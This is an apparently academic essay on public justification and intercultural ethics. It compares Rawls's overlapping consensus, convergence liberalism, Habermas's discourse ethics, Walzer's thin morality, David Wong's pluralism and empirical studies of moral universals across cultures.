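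An example from Billingham, in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, can serve to compare the tests. A law would require car owners to buy and service a device that makes exhaust gases less harmful to the environment. People might support it for these reasons:

| Reason for the law | Shareable | Accessible | Intelligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust fumes make people ill | Probably | Yes | Yes |
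| A particular climate model predicts that the law will slow warming | No | Yes | Yes |
| God has entrusted the earth to human care | No | Disputed | Yes |
| The device saves fuel (from a driver who has misread the label) | No | No | No |

The climate model passes the accessibility test because scientists agree on the general method behind it, even though they dispute the models that make specific predictions. The driver's reason fails even the most lenient test because, by his own standards, he should have read the label properly.

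The religious reason is harder to classify. Vallier argues that many religious reasons are accessible, because natural theologians try to prove God's existence and goodness by reason alone and their arguments contain no gross errors. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism’s Accessibility Requirement* rejects this because theologians may wrongly believe they are using universal standards. Nagasena's argument against the self raises the same issue. He asks the king to consider how seeing and hearing work rather than telling him to trust scripture. If the lawyer thinks Nagasena reasons competently from experience that anyone can check, she should count the doctrine of no-self as accessible, even though she rejects it.

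Habermas's demand that people agree for the same reasons comes closest to shareability, the test that requires people to be most alike. Accessibility requires them to share some standards. Intelligibility requires even less, since the lawyer only has to see that the monk reasons well as a Buddhist. They still need some common ground, because she can't judge his reasoning without a sense of what follows from what.

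### Rawls's two layers of reasons

The American political philosopher John Rawls tried to give citizens shared reasons without asking them to give up their own. *Political Liberalism* (Rawls 2005, first published in 1993) starts from the observation that people who live under free institutions normally come to hold conflicting but reasonable religious, philosophical or moral worldviews, which he calls comprehensive doctrines. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* reconstructs the argument he builds on this observation. Every reasonable doctrine conflicts with another held by some free and equal citizen, so no legitimate constitution can require people to endorse any one of them. But some conception of justice conflicts with no reasonable doctrine, and a constitution can rest on that conception.

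The argument depends on whether such a conception exists. Rawls tries to produce one as follows:

1. He takes up ideas that he finds in the public culture of a democracy, above all that society is a fair system of cooperation and that citizens are free and equal.
2. From these ideas and principles of practical reasoning, he works out principles of justice. He asks what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society or their own worldview. Because he uses no comprehensive doctrine as a premise, he calls the result a freestanding political conception.
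3. Each citizen then asks whether her own doctrine supports it. A Catholic might find support in her faith, and a follower of John Stuart Mill in his defence of liberty.
4. If all the reasonable doctrines support the conception, there is an overlapping consensus on it.

People in an overlapping consensus thus share the political argument in step 2 and differ over the deeper grounds in step 3. This distinguishes it from a modus vivendi, a settlement that people keep only because it suits them under the present balance of power. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argued that a settlement based on interests alone could not be stable, since it would depend on circumstances that happened to coincide. (Charles Taylor later borrowed the idea of an overlapping consensus for human rights.)

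Rawls leaves most of what people believe alone, but he counts a doctrine as reasonable only if its followers accept constitutional democracy. In a 1998 letter to his publisher, he wrote that the major religions could do so, apart from fundamentalists, and he included Catholicism "since Vatican II". At the Second Vatican Council (1962–65), the Church endorsed a right to religious freedom that earlier popes had condemned, so Catholics had to change their teaching before they could join Rawls's consensus. This made them more like liberals on religious freedom, but they kept nearly all their other teachings. The charge of uniformity is therefore partly true of Rawls, though the change was far smaller than uniformity would require.

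### Acceptance and validity

Habermas and Rawls debated this structure in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1995. Kędziora (2019) reconstructs the exchange in *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice*. Habermas asked whether an overlapping consensus helps show that the principles of justice are right, or shows only that a society governed by them would be stable. He thought that every group's acceptance of a principle does not show that the principle deserves acceptance, just as many people's willingness to take a medicine does not show that it works.

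Rawls replied by distinguishing three kinds of justification:

- *Pro tanto* justification (justification as far as it goes) uses political ideas alone. It corresponds to the freestanding argument.
- Full justification is the work of an individual citizen, who fits the political conception into her own comprehensive doctrine. She may find that her other values outweigh it.
- Public justification takes place when all reasonable citizens have done this and know it. They do not examine one another's doctrines, but they count the fact that everyone's doctrine supports the conception as a reason in its favour.

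Kędziora points out that the *pro tanto* stage already relies on reasons that all reasonable people share, as Habermas wanted, and therefore asks why Rawls needs full justification at all. Habermas made a similar complaint in a response published in 1996, writing that Rawls had made the validity of justice depend on a "lucky convergence of reasonable worldviews". Each citizen consults beliefs that the others cannot inspect, and they then check whether their results match, but they never examine together whether the principles are right.

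In the same response, Habermas granted that such a consensus differs from a compromise because each party accepts the principles for moral reasons. This fits the lawyer and the monk better than his contrast between consensus and compromise did. But he still denied that such a consensus was enough, and asked whether Europe's religious wars could have ended if believers had been unable to defend toleration with moral reasons independent of their religions. Kędziora's account of that history does not support Habermas enough. It describes toleration as taking shape gradually and painfully after the Reformation, and people could well have put up with rival churches before they shared any argument for doing so.

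Kędziora's question about full justification has a good answer. A believer may find the political argument convincing within its limits but think that God forbids what it supports. She needs to know whether she can accept the principles without betraying her other convictions, and no shared argument can settle that for her. Full justification therefore seems better suited to showing that real people can live by the principles wholeheartedly than to proving the principles right.

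This is also where Rawls and Habermas differ most over uniformity. Kędziora says that Rawls leaves reasonable worldviews as they are and looks for common ground elsewhere, while Habermas wants people to put their worldviews through a discussion from which a joint perspective emerges. Habermas's approach protects existing traditions less than Rawls's does, but it gives outsiders and the people within a tradition more chance to correct each other.

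### The case for letting reasons differ

Gaus, Vallier and Billingham think that even Rawls asks citizens to share too much. They begin with the principle that a coercive law is legitimate only if every reasonable citizen has reason to endorse it. In his defence of convergence, Billingham argues that many philosophers invalidly infer from this that there must be a single reason that every citizen has. All the guests at a wedding may have arrived by car without arriving in the same car. Similarly, utilitarians could accept a law because it increases welfare and Christians because it accords with the Bible, and the state would have respected both.

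Convergence theorists limit which reasons can justify a law. Billingham's article on disagreement explains that they correct citizens' obvious mistakes in reasoning and supply information that is easy to obtain, but otherwise take people's values as they are. They also require sufficient reason, which means that each citizen must, all things considered, prefer the law to having no law on the matter. One of Billingham's characters, Becky, thinks that the car law meets these conditions. Another, Colin, replies that the scientific evidence is disputed and that some citizens would find the costs too high. He says Becky has replaced these citizens, without saying so, with others who share her view of the science.

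Colin's reply shows both how convergence protects people who differ and the drawback of that protection. If a citizen can block a law for reasons that nobody else accepts, a state with many different citizens may be able to pass very few laws, as the philosopher Christopher Eberle has objected. Steven Wall has raised the related objection that people disagree about whether a law meets the test. A state that waits until they agree can do hardly anything, but one that goes ahead coerces some people on the basis of a principle they reject, which is what convergence theorists accuse others of doing.

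Billingham replies to Wall that respect for citizens' beliefs and values need not extend to their beliefs about what makes laws legitimate. This is probably the only reply available to him, but it limits how accommodating a convergence view can be. Defenders of the view let people support each law for their own reasons, but they apply one principle of legitimacy to everyone, including those who have no reason to accept it.

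### Can people sincerely accept each other's reasons?

Defenders of shared reasons often appeal to respect. Charles Larmore treats respect for persons as central to political liberalism, and he and others think it requires the state not to coerce people on grounds they cannot reasonably accept. Convergence theorists start from the same idea, so appealing to respect cannot settle the issue unless someone shows that relying on unshared reasons is disrespectful. Paul Weithman argues instead from the stability of a society whose members share reasons.

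Quong tries to supply the missing argument by appealing to sincerity. Under his principle, a person may endorse a proposal only if she reasonably believes that she and the others are each justified in endorsing it. *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement* (Tyndal 2019) quotes the principle in full. Suppose the lawyer supports the health records law because of autonomy and the monk supports it because of no-self. The lawyer thinks no-self is false. According to Quong, she must then think the monk is not justified in supporting the law, and she cannot sincerely present it to him as one he has reason to accept. The monk is in the same position towards her.

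Billingham replies that a person can be justified in a false belief. Aristotle had good grounds, given what he knew, for thinking that the sun went round the earth. Similarly, Deborah, who does not accept the authority of the Torah, can see that Charles, who does, has a reason not to eat pork. Billingham calls this open justification, meaning that a conclusion follows from what someone already believes, together with adequate information and competent reasoning. Quong can accept that open justification exists but deny that it is enough, because on his view sincerity requires Deborah to think that people like Charles are actually justified.

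Sincerity does not seem to require that much. A principle of sincerity ought to rule out manipulation, and Tyndal describes a clear case. Ari knows that Sky's beliefs are badly formed and that the inferences he urges on her are invalid, but he presses them because they lead her to his conclusion. The lawyer does not manipulate the monk if she tells him openly that she rejects no-self but thinks his own beliefs give him good reason to support the law. Ari could also manipulate Sky with bad arguments about public health, which is clearly a public reason, so a ban on unshared reasons would not prevent manipulation.

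Quong's argument has another problem. If the monk's reasons depend on his own outlook, then no-self is a reason for him. If they depend on what is true regardless of his outlook, then the lawyer should think that autonomy is also a reason for him, even though he doesn't recognise it. She can believe that he has no reason only if a reason must be both true and available to him from his own outlook. Quong may well want to require both, but that requirement needs its own defence, and the appeal to sincerity doesn't provide one.

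Tyndal also separates proposing a law from demanding that others obey it. A citizen who explains her religious reasons for a law has not forced anyone to do anything, and others remain free to find those reasons unconvincing. But his "soft convergence" model keeps part of the consensus view, since people may rely on reasons that others do not share only if those reasons meet common standards of inference and evidence. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* asks for more, since its common standards include political values such as liberty and equality of opportunity. It objects to requiring only that reasons be intelligible, arguing that when others certify a reason as justified by its holder's private standards, they confirm only that the reason is private.

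### From fellow citizens to other cultures

Most of this debate concerns people who live under one government, and Rawls's requirement to give public reasons is narrower still. It covers only constitutional essentials and basic justice, and it binds only judges, officials, candidates for office, and citizens when they consider what those people ought to do. Churches, universities and newspapers are exempt, because he wants full and open discussion there. Under Rawls's requirement, a monk and a lawyer who compare their views of privacy at a conference can therefore offer whatever reasons they like.

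The argument from respect is also much weaker between cultures, because it starts from coercion, such as the state punishing a driver who refuses to fit the device. A monk in Bangkok who tells a lawyer in Amsterdam that she misunderstands privacy does not force her to do anything, so she has no such complaint if his reasons are Buddhist. She would have a stronger complaint if their governments were negotiating a binding treaty on health data and he wanted to base it on the doctrine of no-self.

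Habermas's demand still applies in this changed setting, because he derives it from the claim that a norm is right, which people can make without any power to enforce the norm. For the same reason, a successful defence of convergence would not refute him. Billingham may show that a state can legitimately impose a law on people who accept it for different reasons, but he does not show that those people have found out whether the law is right. In his own example, Deborah still thinks that Charles is mistaken about pork.

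The three tests carry over to other cultures more easily than Rawls's starting points do. He could begin with the idea of citizens as free and equal because he found it in the public culture of a democracy. Someone who holds the older Thai view that people have privacy in proportion to their rank may not accept that idea. Tyndal's standards of evidence and inference require fewer assumptions, and people can use them to establish what officials do with health records and who suffers as a result. To conclude that officials must stop, people also need a shared moral premise, or different ones that support the same conclusion.

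## The trilemma, and agreement through a shared procedure

Suppose that a monk in Bangkok and a lawyer in Amsterdam do find a moral premise in common. Both now oppose the sale of health records because it leaves sick people at the mercy of whoever buys them. They grew up with different books and teachers, so how did they come to hold the same reason? There seem to be three possible explanations:

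- A shared procedure: both followed rules of argument that anyone could follow, and the rules led them to the same reason. Critics complain that such rules come from one culture, which then judges the others by its own standards.
- Shared values: both traditions already taught concern for the sick. Critics complain that cultures in serious disagreement share too few values, or share them only in terms too general to settle anything.
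- Chance: two unconnected lines of thought happened to end in the same place. Critics complain that luck gives the pair nothing to say to a third person who thinks differently, and that it may desert them over the next norm.

If all three complaints are sound, people of different cultures can meet Habermas's demand for shared reasons only by imposing one culture's standards, by being alike already, or by accident. This trilemma is a reconstruction from parts familiar in writing on ethics across cultures, but no single author seems to have stated it in this form.

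Wong comes closest, arguing that if each culture justifies a norm in its own way, nobody has an "overarching position" from which to decide which justifications are legitimate. He turns to shared values instead. Evanoff (2006), in *Intercultural Ethics*, warns against assuming that people from different cultures share either values or ways of reasoning, but he thinks they can build common ground by talking, which may be a way out of the trilemma. Hongladarom accepts something close to chance, since he derives the authority of norms from facts that people at a given time "happen to agree on" and not from their rationality. But he explains the agreement partly by shared human goals, such as communication and cooperation, so luck and shared values are sometimes hard to tell apart.

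### What people share when they share no values

Evanoff calls the most ambitious view of what a shared procedure can achieve modernism. It holds that all human beings reason alike about the same world, so they should reach the same conclusions in both morality and science, and anyone who disagrees has observed or reasoned badly. Evanoff rejects this view because people in different cultures reason differently and find different meanings in the same world. He adds that people who hold it may lose the ability to criticise their own tradition because they mistake its ideas for universal ones.

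Habermas is more cautious. He relies on people arguing with one another, and doesn't expect them to reach the same answers by thinking alone. In *Communicative Ethics*, he imagines a community that has lost the way of life that used to settle its moral questions. Its members still have conflicts and still believe that reasons can resolve them, and they don't want to fight or bargain. They first try to agree on what a good life is, and fail. All they have left in common is that they are arguing. Habermas calls this a "rather meager basis" for morality, but thinks two principles can be built on it.

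The more general principle is the discourse principle, (D). Under (D), norms can claim validity only if everyone concerned could accept them in an argument about what people should do. Accepting a norm here means agreeing to it in the strict sense, not striking a bargain. (D) does not specify how to conduct the argument or guarantee that any norm would meet its condition.

The universalization principle (U) is a rule for moral arguments. Under it, a norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that universal compliance would have for each person's interests and values.

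Suppose the participants are considering a rule that would let hospitals pass patients' records to insurers. They ask what would happen if every hospital did so. Healthy people might pay lower premiums, while a woman with epilepsy might find no insurer willing to take her. She objects because the rule would harm her, and at first only she holds this reason. The others then have to consider the rule from her position as well as their own. If they conclude that nobody in her position could be expected to accept it, her reason has become one that they all hold. On Habermas's account, this is how people who start with different reasons can end up with the same ones. They may also have to revise how they describe themselves and each other. An insurer who has thought of the woman only as a bad risk may need to drop that description before he can understand her objection.

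Habermas's 1983 version of (U) mentioned only people's interests, and it required them to prefer the norm's consequences to those of the known alternatives. A later version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside it, adds people's values and leaves out the comparison. Adding values makes the principle fairer to the monk, whose worry about greed is not obviously an interest of his. But leaving out the comparison seems a mistake. A strict secrecy rule also has a drawback, slower research into epilepsy, and participants can hardly say whether they accept that drawback without asking what they would get instead.

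### From rules of argument to a moral principle

Habermas thinks that people commit themselves to (U) by arguing at all. He assumes that people argue in every culture, at least informally, and that nothing else could do the same job. Anyone who argues in earnest has to presuppose that:

1. nobody who could make a relevant contribution is shut out;
2. all participants have an equal chance to contribute;
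3. they mean what they say;
4. nobody is under pressure, so that only the better reasons move people to say yes or no.

Habermas identifies rules like these by looking for performative contradictions, in which what a speaker says conflicts with what she does in saying it. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." An official who said "We convinced the patients by locking them out of the meeting" would also be contradicting himself, because shutting people out of a discussion is not a way of convincing them. Karl-Otto Apel, who founded discourse ethics with Habermas, thought this kind of argument could prove the basic norms of morality once and for all, but Habermas uses it only to find the rules of argument.

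Some old texts suggest that these rules are not purely Western. Schelkshorn's *Dialogische Vernunft und die Grundlagen interkultureller Ethik* recounts that the monk Nagasena, before debating with King Milinda, insisted that they talk as scholars do. He explained that scholars refute one another and concede points without anger, whereas kings punish people who contradict them. Schelkshorn also mentions the ancient Chinese state of Zheng, where people discussed their rulers' merits and faults every evening. The minister Zichan thought that forbidding this would be like damming a river until it burst. Nagasena's requirement is very close to Habermas's fourth condition. But he was describing debates among the wise, and neither story shows that everyone had a right to join in, which is Habermas's first condition.

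Habermas derives (U) from these conditions and a further premise about what it means to justify a norm. If everyone concerned takes part on equal terms, honestly and without pressure, only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests and values can affect the result. Any norm they accept will therefore satisfy (U).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of Habermas's critics accept this derivation, and William Rehg is possibly the only follower who does. The main problem is the added premise. As Schelkshorn points out, Habermas takes justifying a norm to mean showing that it is "equally good" for everyone it affects. This already contains the idea of justice that the derivation was supposed to establish. The German philosophers Albrecht Wellmer and Ernst Tugendhat made the same objection, and Tugendhat called the premise a mere restatement of (U).

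The older Thai view of privacy as a privilege of rank helps show what is missing. A nobleman could let his servants speak, answer them honestly and threaten nobody, but still conclude that their privacy matters less than his because his ancestors served the kingdom. He seems to have kept all four rules. Habermas can reply that the servants would not agree. But that need not change the nobleman's mind unless he already believes that a norm requires the agreement of everyone under it, which is (D). Habermas thinks it would be hard to dispute that (D) is neutral, given that all cultures argue. This doesn't follow, because people can argue without giving everyone concerned a veto over the conclusion.

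What people owe each other as partners in an argument also differs from what they owe each other as human beings. Schelkshorn illustrates this with a case in which Nazi henchmen ask a householder whether Jews are hiding in his home. If his only duty were to help establish the truth, he would have to tell them. But he must lie, because the people in hiding are vulnerable and need his protection. Schelkshorn uses the case against Apel, who he thinks confused the two kinds of duty. Apel could answer that armed men at the door are not taking part in an argument, so its rules do not apply to them. That seems right, but it explains only why the householder may lie, and his duty to protect the people in hiding must have another source.

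Habermas avoids Apel's confusion by insisting that the rules of argument are not moral duties. He uses this to deny that he has assumed the morality he wants to derive. But the less moral content the rules have, the more the added premise must supply.

Over time, Habermas came to present (U) as a hypothesis, supported by further premises about how societies modernise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes these additions as a tacit admission that the derivation had failed. The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib had proposed dropping (U) and defending (D) with openly moral premises of universal respect and equal reciprocity. Her proposal is more straightforward, but if people must accept equal respect before the procedure can give them the same reasons, their agreement depends partly on a shared value.

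Even people who accept both principles would find them hard to apply on a global scale. A rule on genetic data affects people not yet born and millions who will never attend a meeting about it, so Habermas has to let participants speak for absent people by imagining their points of view. The Stanford entry objects that this leaves almost no difference between a real discussion and one person's private reflection. The philosopher Christopher McMahon sees a deeper problem in requiring everyone to judge a norm jointly. If each participant has to wait for everyone else's verdict, nobody has a basis for forming her own. Habermas could reply that people form provisional judgments and revise them as they listen. But then the procedure improves individual judgment, which is a more modest achievement than making a norm valid.

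### A global dialogue in two stages

Habermas returned to the question of other cultures in *Auch eine Geschichte der Philosophie* (2019), a two-volume history of how Western philosophy separated itself from religion. He calls the outcome postmetaphysical thinking, which appeals neither to revelation nor to a final account of reality and treats its conclusions as open to challenge. The political theorist Simone Chambers examines his case for it in *Intercultural Dialogue and the Universal Claims of Post-Metaphysical Reason*, a 2022 essay in *The Review of Politics*. Habermas concedes that a history of Western thought can at most establish "internal validity", meaning roughly that Westerners had good reasons, by their own lights, to think in this way. Anyone who claims that this way of thinking is valid for others too must defend it in a worldwide discussion where everyone takes part as an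 equal and is ready to learn.

He then imagines such a discussion, held to find principles of justice for a world that has no global government but needs common rules on matters such as climate, trade and pandemics. The participants belong to religious and philosophical traditions that go back to the Axial Age, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for the centuries around 500 BCE when Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and the Greek philosophers taught. Habermas asks what the participants would have to accept about the discussion itself to make progress, and does not try to predict what they would agree on.

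In the first stage, they look for norms on which their worldviews converge. A Buddhist delegation might support a treaty on health data because it restrains greed, and a Kantian one because it respects autonomy. Neither asks for the treaty to declare its doctrine true. Habermas calls this attitude weak secularism, because the convergence of worldviews makes a norm publicly acceptable, whatever religious grounds each side has for it. Believers have to distinguish what they hold sacred from what they can expect others to accept. He thinks followers of all the major worldviews have more or less learned to do this.

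The second stage demands freestanding secular reasons, which do not depend on any of the worldviews, are acceptable to anyone, and remain open to challenge. Habermas thinks the first stage is enough for coordination, since each delegation can rely on the other to keep the treaty. But suppose a third government, which believes in neither Kantian autonomy nor the doctrine of no-self, wants to sell its citizens' records and asks what is wrong with that. The two delegations can reply that they agree with each other, but their agreement is not a reason why the sale is wrong. Habermas thinks a full justification would require a reason that the third government could also accept.

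The third government's case shows why such a reason would be useful, but not that every agreement needs one. If that government had a religious tradition that condemned profiting from the sick, the first stage would have included that government too.

Habermas's account of moral validity also makes the demand harder to defend. When engineers agree that a bridge is safe, their agreement is only evidence of its safety, and the bridge may still fall. Habermas thinks that no moral order exists independently of people as the bridge does, and that agreement in discourse helps make a norm valid. If every worldview supported a norm after long and open discussion, it would be difficult to say what the norm still lacked. He would presumably answer, as he did to Rawls, that only a joint examination counts. But groups could examine each other's reasons closely and still end up with different ones.

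### Testing the rules by the rules

Habermas proposed the dialogue to find out whether postmetaphysical thinking is valid for everyone. But by the second stage, the participants have to argue as postmetaphysical thinkers do, so they must adopt the method they came to examine. Habermas acknowledges that this seems to give the secular West an unfair advantage, since it sets the rules of the conversation. Chambers agrees that Habermas cannot avoid the problem.

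Some circularity is unavoidable, because nobody can assess a way of reasoning without reasoning. A circular test can still be informative if it can produce a bad result. People use their eyes to read an optician's chart, but they can learn from it that they see poorly. It is much less clear how the second stage could produce a bad result for secular reason. A participant might say that scripture has the last word on questions of justice. Her objection would count towards a full justification only if she supported it with secular reasons, and doing so would concede that scripture does not have the last word.

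Habermas replies that the West arrived at these rules through a long learning process, which began when people who disagreed radically needed shared norms. Other societies now face the same need, so they have a reason to try the rules and may find them useful despite their Western origin. But as Chambers notes, postmetaphysical reason is still the only test of its own validity.

Chambers therefore offers a more practical defence. She reads the second stage as a description of what complete justification would require, which people never fully achieve. On her reading, people can join the conversation without meeting that standard or giving up their religious arguments. Global crises force governments and peoples to negotiate anyway, and in the process they can learn which conditions make agreements stable and justified. Westerners have as much to learn as anyone, including from postcolonial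 critics of the West's actions. She considers the worry that this account makes the triumph of Western reason look inevitable, and answers that Habermas is often very pessimistic about whether humanity will solve its problems at all.

Her reading removes much of the unfairness, since a monk can take part as a monk. It doesn't entirely remove the circularity, because his contribution is still judged by the standard of secular reasons and falls short of it. Her appeal to what people learn in practice is also in tension with Habermas's complaint that Rawls's consensus might show only stability. If stability is weak evidence for that consensus, it should be weak evidence for the rules of dialogue too.

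Wong raises a similar problem about pragmatic arguments, which recommend a norm for its practical benefits. He writes that a government that ignores them is at worst incompetent, not morally wrong. He also thinks such arguments rely on a value of their own, usually economic progress, which not every culture ranks first and which powerful countries can use as a cover for domination. Chambers can answer part of this, because avoiding a pandemic matters even to people who care little about growth. But the need to avoid one shows only that they must cooperate, not whether they must do so on equal terms.

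### The charge of Eurocentrism

Critics outside discourse ethics often put the complaint more bluntly as a charge of Eurocentrism, the habit of treating European history and ideas as the standard for everyone. Habermas admits that his history focuses on Europe, and that Western powers have used claims to universal validity to justify domination and exploitation.

Intercultural philosophy emerged as a movement in the German-speaking countries in the late 1980s. Schelkshorn recounts in *Interkulturelle Philosophie und der Diskurs der Moderne* that Ram Adhar Mall and Franz Wimmer criticised Western histories of philosophy for their narrowness and drew attention to the beginnings of philosophy outside Europe. Mall saw "insoluble difficulties" in any attempt to define universal forms of understanding by formal features of language. Raúl Fornet-Betancourt, who writes from a Latin American perspective,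 classed discourse ethics among the "monocultural" reforms of philosophy, even though it is a theory of dialogue between equals. Wimmer proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a philosophical thesis should not be regarded as well founded if people from only one cultural tradition helped to produce it.

Habermas developed (U) by reworking Kant using ideas from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, so Wimmer's rule counts against it. This is a reason for caution but doesn't refute (U), because people from one tradition can be the first to find a sound argument, as has often happened in mathematics. The rule is more persuasive in ethics, where philosophers have no proofs to rely on and easily mistake what is familiar to them for what is obvious to everyone.

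A more damaging criticism concerns the premises Habermas added after the derivation of (U) failed. He defends (U) partly by describing modernisation as a process in which societies learn. The American philosopher Amy Allen, building on the Argentine-Mexican philosopher Enrique Dussel and others, argues that this commits him to a story of progress in which modern Europe is the most advanced. In *Decolonizing Philosophy*, Rees (2017) makes a related objection to Jaspers's Axial Age, which he considers full of the Eurocentrism that Habermas wants to overcome. Rees thinks a different historical argument in Habermas's own writings would serve Habermas better.

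Habermas's view that cultures modernise along their own paths answers the accusation that he wants them to copy Europe. It does not answer Allen's objection, because some societies could still count as having learned more than others, and (U) would be among the things the advanced ones had learned. Another contributor to the same symposium doubts whether the learning went as smoothly as Habermas's history suggests. The American revolutionaries ignored the rights of indigenous peoples, and European Enlightenment thinkers hardly noticed the revolution in Haiti. These failures make it harder to cite Western history as evidence that the West's procedures bring people to recognise everyone's claims. They do not show that equality is a bad principle, and critics of slavery and colonial rule have often appealed to it.

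Schelkshorn argues that the theory itself is Eurocentric. He accuses Apel and Habermas of an "intellectualistic fallacy", the reduction of morality to the norms of rational argument. The Quechua peoples of the Andes, he reports, summed up their morality in three commandments: do not lie, do not stop working, do not steal. They regarded work as part of sustaining life in the whole cosmos. In a discussion governed by (U), a Quechua farmer could mention this belief as one of her values, and the others would have to consider how a norm affected it, but she could not offer it as the reason why everyone must respect the land. The same restriction applies to a Catholic or a Kantian metaphysician, as Habermas would say, but it demands little of people who already think of morality as a set of fair rules between persons.

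Schelkshorn knew the problem at first hand. From 1989 to 2007, Apel and other European discourse ethicists held a series of meetings with Latin American philosophers of liberation, whose work starts from the situation of the poor. Schelkshorn admires Apel for this and calls the exchange historic. But he thinks Apel obstructed it by equating morality with the norms of argument, since a hungry person has a claim to food whether or not anyone invites her to a discussion.

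He also complains that discourse ethicists tend to meet such criticism by accusing the critics of performative self-contradiction. The accusation is fair when a critic gives reasons for thinking that reasons don't matter. But Mall and Wimmer object only to one account of what reasoning together involves, which they can do without contradicting themselves.

Schelkshorn wants to repair discourse ethics, because he finds that intercultural philosophers are often vague about what dialogue is and how to justify a norm. He would keep the commitment to open argument and add the broad idea that morality is about the well-being of human and other life, though cultures interpret well-being differently. The Quechua farmer could then argue from her own understanding of well-being. But besides arguing openly, participants must already care about well-being, and their ideas of it must overlap enough for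 one person's reason to matter to another.

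## Agreement from values that cultures already share

Schelkshorn's repair of discourse ethics works only if people already care about some of the same things. Under the second option in the trilemma, they do, because their traditions teach some of the same values.

The American philosophers Michael Walzer and David Wong have developed versions of this idea. Walzer starts from moral words that people recognise on strangers' placards, and Wong starts from the functions that any morality has to serve. David Wong is not the Wong of *What Should We Share?*, who also turned to shared values. Anthropologists and psychologists have since gathered much evidence about what cultures share, but they have measured different things. People in two cultures may share verdicts, if they call the same conduct good or bad. They may share priorities, if they rank goods in the same order. Or they may share reasons,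 which Habermas asks for and researchers have studied least.

### Thin morality inside thick moralities

Walzer opens *Thick and Thin* (1994) by describing a 1989 television clip of people marching through Prague with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what the signs meant and recognised the values as ones he also held. He thinks the marchers wanted fairly simple things, such as an end to arbitrary arrests.

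Walzer calls a moral argument thick if it is full of local references and depends on a network of meanings that insiders know. Thin morality is what people of different cultures can recognise in one another's arguments. As Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* explains, it includes objections to tyranny, brutality and the oppression of the poor. Walzer thinks moralities are thick from the beginning and the thin part consists of features that recur in many of them, rather than a short common code to which each culture added its own customs. He also rejects Habermas's shared procedure because he thinks its rules of discussion already presuppose much of the thick morality of modern democracies.

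If thin morality exists only inside thick moralities, though, the marchers and their viewers may not share reasons, even though they all condemn arbitrary arrest. Asked what is wrong with it, a Czech dissident might recall his country's history, a Kantian would mention autonomy, and a Buddhist might describe the officials' delusion and anger. Walzer could answer that "they are locking up people who have done nothing" is itself a reason, and that everyone watching accepts it. But they would share only this first reason, not the deeper ones behind it. His view therefore falls between shared values and agreement for different reasons.

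The Prague clip is also a favourable case for Walzer, because Americans and Czechs share much religious and political history, and most of his readers already opposed communist governments. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found substantial evidence that people condemn a harmful act less if it happened far away or long ago, or if an authority approved of it. People may recognise a distant injustice but mind it less than one at home, so the recognition Walzer describes may not move them to do much.

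### Moralities that serve the same functions

David Wong tries to explain why the same features recur. David Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, describes moralities as products of human culture that serve two functions. They promote and regulate cooperation between people, and they help each person to bring her own conflicting motives into some order. His argument runs roughly as follows:

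1. A morality is adequate only if it performs these functions for human beings as they are.
2. Human beings have physical needs, social needs and a need for knowledge, and their motives range from selfish to altruistic.
3. These facts rule some moralities out. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Natural Moralities*, a review of his earlier book, gives the example of reciprocity. Because self-interest runs deep, nobody can count on pure altruism, so every adequate morality must include a norm of returning good for good in some fitting way.
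4. The facts do not single one morality out, because people can cooperate and order their motives under quite different norms.

David Wong concludes that there is a "bounded plurality" of true or most justified moralities, some centred on relationships and community and others on personal autonomy and rights. He calls this relativism because it denies that any single morality is the true or most justified one, but it does not make every culture's norms right for that culture. His standard is therefore firmer than Hongladarom's appeal to prevailing norms. A morality that let the strong take what they liked and give nothing back would fail Wong's test even if everyone adopted it.

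However, the test seems to permit a lot. The nobleman who thinks his servants' privacy matters less than his own may feed and protect them in exchange for their service, and they may consider this a fitting return. If so, the norm of reciprocity does not count against treating privacy as a privilege of rank.

One can also ask why a morality should be judged by these functions at all. A monk might say that morality exists to free beings from suffering and that smoother cooperation is a by-product. David Wong's account can accommodate this view, since his second function covers ideals of a worthwhile life. He observes that Confucians admire a well-performed ritual for its beauty as well as for the respect it expresses. But the second function excludes less as it covers more such ideals.

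### What people everywhere call good

The largest body of evidence for shared values concerns cooperation. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people in all cultures would approve of seven kinds of conduct, from helping one's family to respecting other people's property. To test this, they took a stratified random sample of 60 well-documented societies from an archive of anthropologists' reports. They gathered 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from 603 sources and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven as good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn a man admiration because it showed that he was not afraid.

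In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the work to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each value (for property, these included "ownership" and "birthright") and counted them in 9,653 paragraphs. The table gives the share of societies in which each method detected each value.

| Value | Coded by hand, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, all 256 |
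|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (the word count adds generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fair division of disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect for property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The near-unanimous result of the first study partly reflects its method. The coders treated the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a sign of approval, and two of the three coders also wrote the study. The figure for fairness is low partly because they left out ordinary sharing and counted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. Still, they looked for societies that condemned these kinds of conduct and found none among the 60.

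The word count covers more societies but doesn't add much certainty. When Alfano and colleagues checked it against the paragraphs already coded by hand, it correctly picked out 110 of the 138 about family values but wrongly picked out another 469. It also doesn't distinguish praise from blame. They argue that it probably errs about equally often in the new societies, so the seven values are about as common there as in the original 60. That seems reasonable, but it relies on the first study's findings more than it tests them again.

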